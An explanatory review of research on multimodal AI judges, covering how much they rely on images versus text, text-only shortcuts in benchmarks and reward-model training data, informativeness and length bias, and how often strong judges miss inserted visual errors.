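# Do multimodal AI judges use the image, the query and the response together, and what do benchmarks with text-only shortcuts hide?

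## What a multimodal judge does and what a shortcut is

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades other models' answers to questions about images. It takes the question, the image and one or two answers, then scores the single answer or picks the better of the two. Researchers call the practice MLLM-as-a-Judge or VLM-as-a-Judge, after multimodal large language models and vision-language models, two names for models that accept images as well as text. It grew out of text-only work in which language models graded each other's writing. Images add a new problem, because a judge can give a confident verdict and reasons for it without using the image. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the usual tests would catch it.

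### Why models grade models

When a question has one short answer, a program can grade responses by comparing strings. This works poorly for captions or explanations of charts, because good ones can be worded in many ways. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models as graders in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* because metrics that look for exact matches, or that measure the distance between numerical representations of two texts, miss the finer criteria an evaluator cares about.

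People can do the marking, but it is slow and expensive. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, offered expert annotators $250 an hour to label answers in mathematics and thirty college subjects. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, studied judges that read screenshots of an AI agent operating a computer for up to a hundred steps. Producing 1,019 labelled runs took roughly 800 hours of human work. Training an agent can require millions of such judgments, and Sun and colleagues describe handing them to a model as "fast becoming the de-facto practice".

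Some verdicts become benchmark scores when a judge marks a model's open-ended answers and the marks determine the model's place on a leaderboard. Other verdicts determine which data are kept. *DatBench* (2026), which prunes existing vision benchmarks, used a judge to review questions that every tested model had failed and remove those it found ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. It removed 335 of the 1,948 chart questions in ChartQAPro (17.2 percent). *FineVision* (2025), a project on open training data, prompts a model to rate from 1 to 5 how far a question depends on visual information and how well the image supports answering it.

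Judges also choose among outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The same scores can serve as a training signal, and a judge used this way is called a reward model. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses its judge in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes a group of answers and then shifts towards the ones that scored above the group's average. A wrong verdict in a benchmark distorts only one number, but in training the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

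### Three inputs and the ways to ask for a verdict

A multimodal judge takes a query (what the user asked), an image (what the user asked about) and a response (the answer being judged). In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) define the judge as a function of all three, f(Q, I, R) = y, where y is a score from 1 to 10. In their example, the query is "What is this?", and the judge must compare the response with the image to tell whether it names the right object. They therefore describe judging as verifying an answer rather than guessing which answer is likely. They call the tendency to decide from some of the inputs instead of integrating them all *compositional bias*.

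In single scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a number or a grade. The scale varies by study. Chen and colleagues used 1 to 5. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They gave the judge no answer key, so it could check the facts only against the picture.

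In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same query and picks the better one, or sometimes can call a tie. Ranking applies the same idea to more than two responses. Yang and colleagues had people rank the answers of eight models from best to worst, then tested whether judges could pick the best answer from a sample of four.

Some judges write their verdict in words, often after a short analysis. Others output only a number, because their builders replaced the part of the model that generates text with a small component that produces a single score. These judges can still compare two responses by scoring each one and picking the one with the higher score.

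A judge that writes its verdict usually works from a prompt that lists criteria, commonly accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that only accuracy requires the image, since a reader can form a view on the other four from the text alone.

### How researchers test the judges

Researchers usually test a judge by having it and human annotators evaluate the same responses, then counting how often they agree. For pairwise comparison, the measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. Random guessing would score about 50 percent when ties are not allowed.

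Chen and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind for multimodal judges. They drew 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, covering captions, mathematics, charts, text in photographs and more, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. Six of the paper's authors did the human labelling. The benchmark tested three judging modes, with a separate measure for each:

| Mode | Measure of agreement with people | GPT-4V's result |
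|---|---|---|
| Scoring, 1 to 5 | Correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.490 |
| Pairwise, ties allowed | Accuracy | 63.6% |
| Pairwise, ties left out | Accuracy | 77.3% |
| Ranking a batch | Edit distance (0 is perfect) | 0.361 |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, was the best judge in the study overall, but its scores matched human scores only loosely. Weaker judges did worse partly because they gave nearly everything a 4. Agreement with humans looked much better when judges compared pairs of responses, the format most later benchmarks use.

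Two of those later benchmarks recur throughout this literature. VL-RewardBench (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 pairs with human-checked labels, covering general queries, visual hallucinations and reasoning. Most are pairs that a whole group of small models had misjudged. Multimodal RewardBench, from Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta, has 5,211 pairs in six areas, including safety and specialist knowledge. Its labels come from experts for most long answers and from existing answer keys for the rest.

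When the benchmarks were released, the best judges scored about 62 percent on VL-RewardBench (averaged over its three categories) and 72 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. Judges have since improved. Yang and colleagues report 75.0 percent for GPT-5 on VL-RewardBench and 82.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench. Their own small trained judge reached 82.2 percent on VL-RewardBench. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor that also covers image generation and editing, reports 75 to 80 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and above 90 percent for people.

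Judges that did well on VL-RewardBench also tended to pick better answers in best-of-N sampling on MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam with images (the correlation was above 0.9), so these accuracy scores have some practical meaning. But they only measure whether the judge's final verdict is correct, not how the judge reached it.

### The park bench

In an example from Zou and colleagues, a user shows a model a picture of a park bench and asks for the name of the park. Answer A states that the name is not visible in the image. Answer B gives a name and states that it is inscribed on the bench, but there is no such inscription. Human annotators chose Answer A, while the judge chose Answer B using the same criteria.

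Suppose first that a judge sees only the responses. It cannot tell whether either one addresses the question, but B seems better in tone and substance. B sounds knowledgeable because it gives a name and mentions where to find it, while A sounds unable to help.

A judge that sees the query but not the image has even more reason to prefer B, because the user wanted a name and B gives one. B clearly wins on helpfulness, depth and detail, and its story is believable because many park benches carry inscriptions. A suspicious judge might prefer A instead, reasoning that vision models tend to make mistakes like inventing a name. That would still be a guess, because nothing in the text settles whether the inscription exists.

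A judge that uses the image can see that the bench has no inscription, so B's evidence is made up and A is true. The judge still needs the query to decide whether A is useful. If the user had asked for a description of the bench, "the name is not visible" would be just as true but useless.

Zou and colleagues also asked the same model the question directly, without any candidate answers, and it correctly replied that the image did not reveal the name. As a judge, the model had endorsed an answer that contradicted its own correct reply.

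### Text-only shortcuts

If the judge had chosen Answer A, that wouldn't show that it had used the image of the bench. It might have followed the suspicious reasoning above and preferred the more cautious answer as a general rule. A judge that followed this rule would score very well on a benchmark full of invented details.

A text-only shortcut is something in the wording of the query or the response that predicts the right verdict without the image. Multimodal RewardBench has a clear example in its 508 items on social bias, which pair a picture of a person with a question like "Is this person rich or poor?" The correct answer is always "unclear", so a judge that always chooses "unclear" gets all of these items right without the images, and they make up almost a tenth of the benchmark. The items are a proper test of bias, since a good judge should give the same verdict for every face, but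 they don't test whether the judge uses the image. The existence of a shortcut also doesn't mean that judges use it. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 94.5 percent of these items right, while the smaller Llama 3.2 model, with 11 billion parameters, got 20.9 percent, far below chance.

Shortcuts do more harm when a judge learns them in training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, examined reward models trained on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The standard training objective minimises

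−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the judge's score for a response, given the query and the image, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. It falls by the same amount whether the gap comes from comparing the response with the picture or from a quirk of phrasing, and the quirk is often easier to learn.

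One of their datasets, POVID, shows how such quirks arise. Its creators made the rejected responses by inserting hallucinations into good answers, which tended to add descriptive detail that the query had not asked for. A reward model trained on POVID with images scored 100 percent on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and still scored 98.8 percent when the researchers withheld the images at test time. It had mostly learned to associate unrequested detail with rejected responses. On pairs from another dataset, where that pattern did not hold, a POVID-trained model could fall to 47.8 percent, slightly below chance.

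Response length is an even plainer example. The chosen response is the longer one in 67.8 percent of training pairs in RLHF-V, another dataset that Li and colleagues used, but in only 31.5 percent in POVID. Always picking the longer answer would therefore work fairly well on RLHF-V and badly on POVID, and it doesn't require looking at the image. Models trained on text alone stayed suspiciously accurate even after the lengths were balanced. Shortcuts can be much subtler than length, and Li and colleagues doubt that careful annotation could remove them all.

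### Seeing, using and telling

Arguments about multimodal judges often run together three questions that need different evidence.

We can test a judge's perception by asking it about the image without giving it any responses to grade. The model in the park-bench example passes this test.

Only a judge's verdicts can show whether it uses what it sees. If someone edited the photograph so that the bench bore the name in Answer B, B would become the better answer, and a judge that uses the image should switch to it. If a judge prefers B both before and after the edit, its second verdict is correct, but not because of the image. The same example shows that a judge can read the image correctly and still fail this test.

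The items in a benchmark determine whether it can detect a judge that ignores the image. When the wording of a pair of responses gives the answer away, such a judge can choose correctly without looking at the image. It will choose incorrectly if the wording points to the wrong answer, but a judge that has merely learned to distrust confident wording may still get that pair right.

The confusion matters most when researchers remove the image. Zou and colleagues did this and found that accuracy barely fell. On its own, that result could mean that the judges perceive images poorly, that they perceive them well enough but ignore them, or that the text was enough to settle most of the pairs. The park bench example gives some reason to doubt that poor perception is the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to judges ignoring the image and how much to the design of the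 test.

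## The view that judges decide mostly from the text

If removing the image barely changes a judge's accuracy, the simplest explanation is that the judge was barely using it. On this view, a multimodal judge decides mostly from the question and the two answers, and the image changes its verdict only occasionally. The evidence comes from general-purpose models prompted to act as judges and from reward models trained for the task.

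### What the image adds to accuracy

Zou and colleagues measure a judge's dependence on the image with the Image Reliance Score (IRS), its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it:

IRS = Acc(query, image, responses) − Acc(query, responses)

The pairs and the human labels are the same with and without the image. A judge that never used the image would score zero. A judge that relied entirely on the image and got 66 percent of pairs right would fall to about 50 percent without it, for a score of about 16 points.

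Zou and colleagues calculated the score for six models on the 7,756 pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench. All figures are percentages, and the IRS is the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | IRS on MLLM-as-a-Judge | IRS on VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge accuracy, without → with image | VL-RewardBench accuracy, without → with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 | 65.46 → 66.45 | 57.92 → 61.12 |
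| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 | 64.94 → 66.92 | 53.71 → 56.25 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 2.82 | 4.02 | 62.46 → 65.28 | 55.44 → 59.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.89 | 2.13 | 53.32 → 56.21 | 42.63 → 44.76 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | −1.01 | 2.52 | 59.96 → 58.95 | 46.31 → 48.83 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | −0.13 | 1.88 | 65.48 → 65.35 | 54.13 → 56.01 |

No judge gained as much as 5 points from the image on either benchmark, and two did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues also split the MLLM-as-a-Judge results for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama by source dataset. The image made little difference on most datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to one kind of task.

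GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on almost two-thirds of the pairs even without seeing the images, so it must have relied on something in the text.

### The pull of the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness, meaning how much an answer offers beyond the bare minimum, such as background, reasons or examples. They gave GPT-4o each query and its two responses without the image, told it to disregard correctness, and asked which response was more informative.

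This let them split each benchmark in two. In the *informativeness-driven subset*, the human annotators preferred the more informative response. In the *correctness-driven subset*, they preferred the less informative one, presumably because the richer response had got something wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two:

Informativeness bias = Acc(informativeness-driven) − Acc(correctness-driven)

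On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o got 85.3 percent of the informativeness-driven pairs right and 26.3 percent of the correctness-driven ones, a bias of 59.0 points. The 26.3 percent is the strongest evidence for this view, because guessing would get 50 percent. GPT-4o chose the more informative but worse response in almost three out of four of these pairs, even though it had the image.

Other judges showed the same pattern on this benchmark:

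| Judge | Accuracy when the more informative answer is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

All five judges score below chance when the more informative answer is wrong. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, has the lowest bias, but largely because it does worse than the others on the informativeness-driven pairs, so its low bias doesn't make it a good judge.

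The correctness-driven pairs make up only 32 percent of MLLM-as-a-Judge (a later section covers what happens when that share changes). A rule that always picked the more informative response, without using the image, would therefore be right about 68 percent of the time. That is slightly better than any of the eight judges in the study did with a standard prompt.

When Zou and colleagues removed the image, the bias grew for every model they compared, by as much as 18.6 points. They argue that the judge can use the image to check the richer response, and that without it the judge must rely mostly on how informative each response looks.

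### Is it just length?

More informative answers are usually longer, and researchers already knew that language models favour long answers when they judge text. Zou and colleagues defined length bias like informativeness bias, as a judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer response minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o, a little over half its informativeness bias, but only 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

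Zou and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter response in each pair by repeating its content or making it wordier, with instructions to add no new information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. The results on VL-RewardBench were similar, with GPT-4o's bias falling from 58.6 to 45.5. About three quarters of GPT-4o's bias therefore remained after the lengths were matched.

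The true remaining bias may be somewhat smaller, because padding makes a response worse as well as longer. The less informative response is usually the one padded, so a judge that dislikes repetition would mark it down, which would look like a preference for the more informative response. But clumsy padding seems unlikely to explain most of a 44.6-point bias, since the same bias was present before any padding.

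### Reward models trained with pictures

Zou and colleagues used general-purpose models as judges. A reward model is trained specifically to judge, on pairs that come with an image, so we might expect it to learn to use the image.

Li and colleagues tested this with InternVL2-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of training pairs: POVID, discussed earlier; VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V chose the preferred responses; and RLHF-V, in which human annotators corrected a model's mistakes. They trained and tested reward models with and without the images, each time testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

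| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Text only | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Models trained and tested without images came within 2 points of models trained and tested with them. This shows that the text in these datasets is enough to predict most of the labels. It doesn't quite show that the models trained with images relied on the text. If the text and the image both indicate which response is better, a model that uses both can still do well without the image.

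To separate the two, Li and colleagues tested each model on the datasets it hadn't trained on, whose quirks of wording differ. Average accuracy for the models with images fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent. The VLFeedback model did best, scoring 89.5 percent on POVID but only 69.0 percent on RLHF-V. The POVID model, which had been perfect on its own data, scored 60.0 percent on VLFeedback and worse than chance on RLHF-V. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, the average accuracy of the model trained on it fell only from 79.3 to 78.8 percent on the other two datasets.

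Suppose a POVID-style query asks what colour a bus is. The good answer says the bus is red, and the bad one adds that it is waiting next to a crowded fruit stand, which isn't in the picture. A reward model could learn to check the image for the fruit stand, but it is easier to mark down any unrequested detail. This shortcut fails when the extra detail is true and useful, or when the bad answer is short. After Li and colleagues made small changes to both responses in one POVID-style pair, both the text-only model and the one trained with images no longer scored the better response higher.

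They also measured how much this matters, using what they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation. For each reward model, they trained a text-only twin from the same starting weights on the same pairs, but without the images. They then tested both on an unfamiliar dataset and subtracted the original model's accuracy on the pairs its twin got wrong from its accuracy on the pairs its twin got right. A model that judges from the image should not be much less accurate on the pairs its twin got wrong. The differences ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with an average of 39.5.

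Li and colleagues present this as a direct measure of dependence on text-only shortcuts, which slightly overstates what it shows. Both models can misjudge a pair because its label is wrong or its two responses are almost equal in quality, even if the models work in different ways. The standard for a better response may also differ between datasets, since GPT-4V set it in one and people set it in another. That difference would lower accuracy on unfamiliar data even if the model used no shortcut.

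Much of the 39.5 points probably comes from shortcuts, though, because retraining with less weight on pairs that could be decided from the text alone reduced the measure in all six combinations of training and test data.

Li and colleagues may have encouraged the shortcuts by keeping the part of the model that processes images fixed during training and adjusting only the rest. Letting the model process images in finer detail generally improved its accuracy on unfamiliar data, but going from 6 to 12 image sections barely reduced its dependence on text.

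### What a small accuracy gap can hide

A low Image Reliance Score seems to mean that the judge gave nearly the same verdicts with and without the image, but that doesn't follow. The image can correct some verdicts and spoil others:

IRS = share of pairs the image corrects − share of pairs the image spoils

GPT-4o's score of 0.99 is the difference between accuracies of 66.45 and 65.46 percent, so the image could have changed anywhere from 1 to 68 percent of its verdicts. For example, it could have corrected 1 percent and made none wrong, or corrected 16 percent and made 15 percent wrong.

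Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, criticise Zou and colleagues' comparison by proving that the gap in accuracy can never be larger than the share of verdicts that change when the image is removed. A large gap therefore shows that many verdicts depend on having the image, but a small gap does not show whether they do.

Label changes can cancel out in this way, leaving overall agreement steady. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked models to label whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a given sentence. In the seven models that came closest to replacing human annotators, adding an image changed about 15 percent of the labels, yet agreement with people stayed at around 54 percent. The models were supposed to ignore the image in this task, so the result doesn't show whether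 they would use a relevant one.

Cai and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary judging. Judges accepted or rejected 180 short answers (96 of them wrong) to questions about images, first with the real image and then with a blank one. GPT-5.4 mini made 95 correct verdicts with the real image and 92 with the blank one, a difference of under 2 percentage points. But it rejected 23 answers with the real image and 104 with the blank one, so at least 81 of its 180 verdicts (45 percent) changed. Many of these changes were probably rejections of answers it could no longer check. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, which may be why it rejected so few of the wrong ones when it could see the image.

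Zou and colleagues' own results suggest that gains and losses from the image partly cancel in the overall IRS. The increase in informativeness bias when the image is removed is, by definition, the IRS on correctness-driven pairs minus the IRS on informativeness-driven pairs. Suppose a judge has an overall IRS of 2 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and its bias grows by the full 18.6 points without the image. The image must then add about 15 points of accuracy on the correctness-driven pairs and subtract about 4 on the rest. Such a judge uses the image a good deal, and does so on the pairs where it matters most. Zou and colleagues' description of judges as "nearly blind to images" is therefore too strong for their own data.

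A few points can also be a large share of what a judge achieves. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of models that answer visual questions, suggests subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing before comparing results:

Share kept without the image = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

With chance at 50 percent, GPT-4o keeps 94 percent of its above-chance accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image, which is as bad as the raw score suggests. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o keeps 71 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 59 percent and Llama 3.2 Vision 58 percent. The image therefore provides about 30 to 40 percent of these judges' above-chance accuracy on that benchmark, much more than the raw drops of 3 or 4 points suggest.

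### Who decides what is informative, and who is right

The informativeness results depend on GPT-4o's labels for which response is more informative. Zou and colleagues checked these labels against human annotations on 100 pairs from each benchmark. The labels matched on 91 percent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 94 percent of the VL-RewardBench pairs. If the remaining errors are random, they put some pairs in the wrong subset and make the bias look smaller than it is.

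The errors might not be random when GPT-4o is also the judge, because it could rate a response as more informative for the same reasons that it later prefers that response. This would inflate its bias. But Llama and LLaVA-OneVision, which come from other developers, have biases of 52.9 and 47.1 points on the same split.

A better objection is that the label "informativeness" is too broad. The prompt told GPT-4o to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and even listed conciseness as part of informativeness. These criteria cover most of what a reader could like about a response without knowing whether it is true. "Informativeness bias" is therefore probably best understood as a preference for whichever response seems better from its text alone. This doesn't weaken the view that text dominates, but it makes informativeness less convincing as the specific cause.

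Errors in the human labels are potentially more serious, because they are concentrated in the correctness-driven subset. Suppose the more informative response really is better in 75 pairs out of 100, and annotators mislabel one pair in ten at random. The correctness-driven subset would contain 22.5 pairs with correct labels and 7.5 with wrong ones, so a quarter of its labels would be wrong, compared with under 4 percent in the other subset. A perfect judge would therefore appear to have an informativeness bias of 21 points.

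Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand before running the tests. This helps, although the same people were looking for the bias and changing the labels. In one pair about a street lined with flags, the annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags. Zou and colleagues considered the other answer, which said there were too many to count, better because the picture shows far more than 27. The correction seems right, but it probably moved the pair into the subset where judges do worst.

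However, label errors alone can't explain a result as low as 26.3 percent. About two-thirds of the labels in the correctness-driven subset would still have to be wrong after hand correction for GPT-4o to be right on even half of the correctly labelled pairs. This calculation assumes that GPT-4o picks the richer response in 85 percent of the mislabelled pairs, as it does when that response is known to be right.

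### What survives, and what newer judges show

Judges' bias grows without the image, which contradicts the claim that they ignore it. A small accuracy gap can't establish that claim either. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that judges often follow the text when it conflicts with the image. Judges do worse than chance when the more attractive response is wrong, and reward models fail where their text-only counterparts fail. Neither result depends on the size of the Image Reliance Score.

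How well a judge does without the image also depends on how much the text reveals about the correct answer. Cai and colleagues' blank-image test, from October 2026, covers 11 judges, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. With the real image and no explanation attached to the answer, the judges on average rejected 42.6 percent of wrong answers and 25.9 percent of right ones, a gap of 16.7 points. This gap, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, shrank by about two-thirds to 5.6 points with a blank image. Gemini 3 Flash's gap fell from 34.5 points to 4.5. One judge, InternVL3.5-14B, separated the answers better with the blank image.

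When each answer came with a short justification, the average gap was 12.9 points with the image and 7.5 without it. The judges kept more than half of this gap without the image, compared with a third for bare answers. The responses in MLLM-as-a-Judge are often long and full of explanation, so it makes sense that GPT-4o could do so much there from the text alone.

These tests don't include the flagship models of late 2026. Cai and colleagues left their strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, out of the blank-image test. Khanbayov and Kurban's newest judge is Gemini 3.5 Flash. When they blanked the image, their four commercial models changed 77 percent of their verdicts on average, compared with 24 percent for four open general-purpose models. The most striking figures for the view that judges decide mostly from the text still come from GPT-4o, released in 2024.

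## The view that judges see the image but follow the response

The park-bench judge endorsed an answer that contradicted its own correct reading of the photograph, and some researchers think multimodal judges commonly fail this way. In this kind of failure, the judge identifies the relevant detail in the image but bases its verdict on the response's description of the scene. Such a judge might change many of its verdicts if the image were removed, but it would still do badly on well-written false answers.

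### Asking the judge directly

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this fault with questions from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. They paired each correct response with an altered copy that got a visual detail wrong, such as a colour or a count, but kept the reasoning intact. The judge made an error if

score(altered response) ≥ score(correct response).

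They also asked the judge the visual question on its own. If it got that wrong too, they attributed the error to misperception. If it answered correctly, it had read the image properly but still failed to mark down the false description, an error they call response anchoring. The figures are percentages of all pairs.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misperception | Errors from response anchoring |
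|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, while Flex-Judge-VL-7B learned to judge from text examples alone. Anchoring is the most common error in both, though only narrowly in Qwen, where it accounts for 54 percent of errors, compared with 60 percent in Flex-Judge.

These are shares of all pairs, so they don't show that anchoring is the more dangerous fault in any one case. If Flex-Judge answered 80 percent of the direct questions correctly, for example, then it misjudged about 18 percent of the pairs whose image it could read and 47 percent of the pairs whose image it couldn't. Anchoring would then account for more errors overall only because correct readings are so much more common.

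A bigger problem is that a model can read the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a judge never follows the response, but each time it looks at an image it has a 25 percent chance of misreading it, and every misreading leads to a wrong verdict. It would misjudge 25 percent of pairs. When asked directly about the image, it would answer correctly on three-quarters of those pairs, so the test would report about 19 percent anchoring and 6 percent misperception, even though every error came from misreading the image.

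Real misreadings vary, though they are not as random as that, because a hard image tends to stay hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. So some of what Park and colleagues count as anchoring is probably unstable perception. Asking each direct question several times would show how much.

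### Why a fluent error gets through

Park and colleagues also compared two kinds of bad response. To make the first kind, a model lists a few details that are visible in the image but not mentioned in the question. It then rewrites the correct response, changing one or more of these details so that the response reaches a wrong answer but keeps its structure and level of detail. To make the second kind, the model also adds a mistake in reasoning.

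Suppose the question is how many people at a table are wearing hats. The correct response counts three on the left and two on the right, for a total of five. A response with only a visual error might count three and one, for a total of four. A response that also has a reasoning error might count three and one but conclude that there are six. Anyone can reject that last response without seeing the picture, because the sum is wrong.

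The untrained judges picked the correct response over the one with two flaws more than 80 percent of the time. When the only error was visual, their accuracy dropped by more than 10 percent. Park and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that existing judges "reject bad reasoning, but miss fluent visual errors".

The likely reason is that a judge can spot a flawed argument from the text alone, but has to check the picture to spot a false description. A fluent response doesn't prompt the judge to check, and it supplies an account of the scene that the judge can use in place of its own. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a response with two kinds of error is worse than a response with one, so even a judge that checked the image carefully would find it easier to reject.

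### How often stronger judges miss an inserted error

Both of these judges are small. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the material given to four much stronger judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered outputs, of which 1,726 are text answers to questions about images and 2,363 are images generated from a text prompt.

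For the text answers, Khan and colleagues chose 600 questions with images from seven existing benchmarks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Gemini then inserted errors of a specified type, such as turning a red car blue, swapping a kimono for a sari, or changing a 15 percent rise in population to 12 percent. Human annotators compared every altered answer with the original and accepted it as an error only if it deserved a lower score without being too obvious or nonsensical. They marked 473 altered answers as harmless, for example because the change only paraphrased the original, and the researchers used these as a control.

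In single scoring, a judge missed an error if it gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it missed the error if it did not pick the original as the sole winner. Khan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, in case the judge favoured one position. In a third set-up, the judge saw the original as a reference answer and missed the error if it gave the altered answer full marks.

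They also varied the prompt. The plain version contained only the material to judge. Other versions added grading rules, a request for a separate verdict on each criterion, such as relevance or visual grounding, or both. The table gives the percentage of errors that each judge missed in text answers.

| Method and prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
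| Single, plain | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Single, rules | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Single, criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Single, criteria and rules | 27.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Pairwise, plain | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pairwise, rules | 13.3 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Pairwise, criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Pairwise, criteria and rules | 11.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
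| With reference answer | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

The judges missed 25 to 48 percent of errors in single scoring and 12 to 23 percent in pairwise comparison. In single scoring, rules alone made all four judges slightly worse, while separate criteria seemed to help a good deal. Gemini missed the fewest errors in pairwise comparison, but it had generated both the original answers and the errors.

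The judges did worse on generated images, missing 32 to 56 percent of errors in single scoring and 18 to 36 percent in pairwise comparison. Violations of physics or common sense, such as shadows pointing towards the light, were the hardest to catch. These results have less to do with response anchoring, because the image is itself the response, so there is no false description to follow.

For text answers, the gap between single scoring and pairwise comparison is good evidence that poor perception isn't the whole problem. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 44.1 percent of errors when it scored answers one at a time and 15.7 percent when it compared them. The images and errors were the same, so GPT-5.4 could apparently see enough to catch many of the errors it missed in single scoring. A judge scoring a single answer has to choose which details to check, but when it compares two answers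 that differ in one detail, the difference shows it what to check.

The miss rates don't show that people would have done better in the judge's place. The annotators worked with a tool that highlighted the changed words, while a judge scoring a single answer had to find the error without that help.

### Verdicts that move when nothing is wrong

The harmless changes make these results harder to interpret. A good judge should lower its score after a real error and leave it unchanged after a paraphrase. The next table inverts Khan and colleagues' figures to show how often a judge's score changed in single scoring.

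| Judge | Plain prompt, after an error | Plain prompt, after a harmless change | Criteria, after an error | Criteria, after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 57.5 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its score after 56 percent of errors and 52 percent of harmless changes, so many of the score changes after errors may have nothing to do with the errors. Scores may still have fallen further after real errors than after harmless changes, but a count of changed scores doesn't measure how far they fell.

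The benefit of scoring criteria separately looks doubtful for the same reason. Judges reacted to more errors when they scored each criterion, but they also reacted to more harmless changes, and that increase was about as large or larger. Khan and colleagues count an error as caught if the score on any relevant criterion changes, so a judge that gives several scores has more chances for one of them to change.

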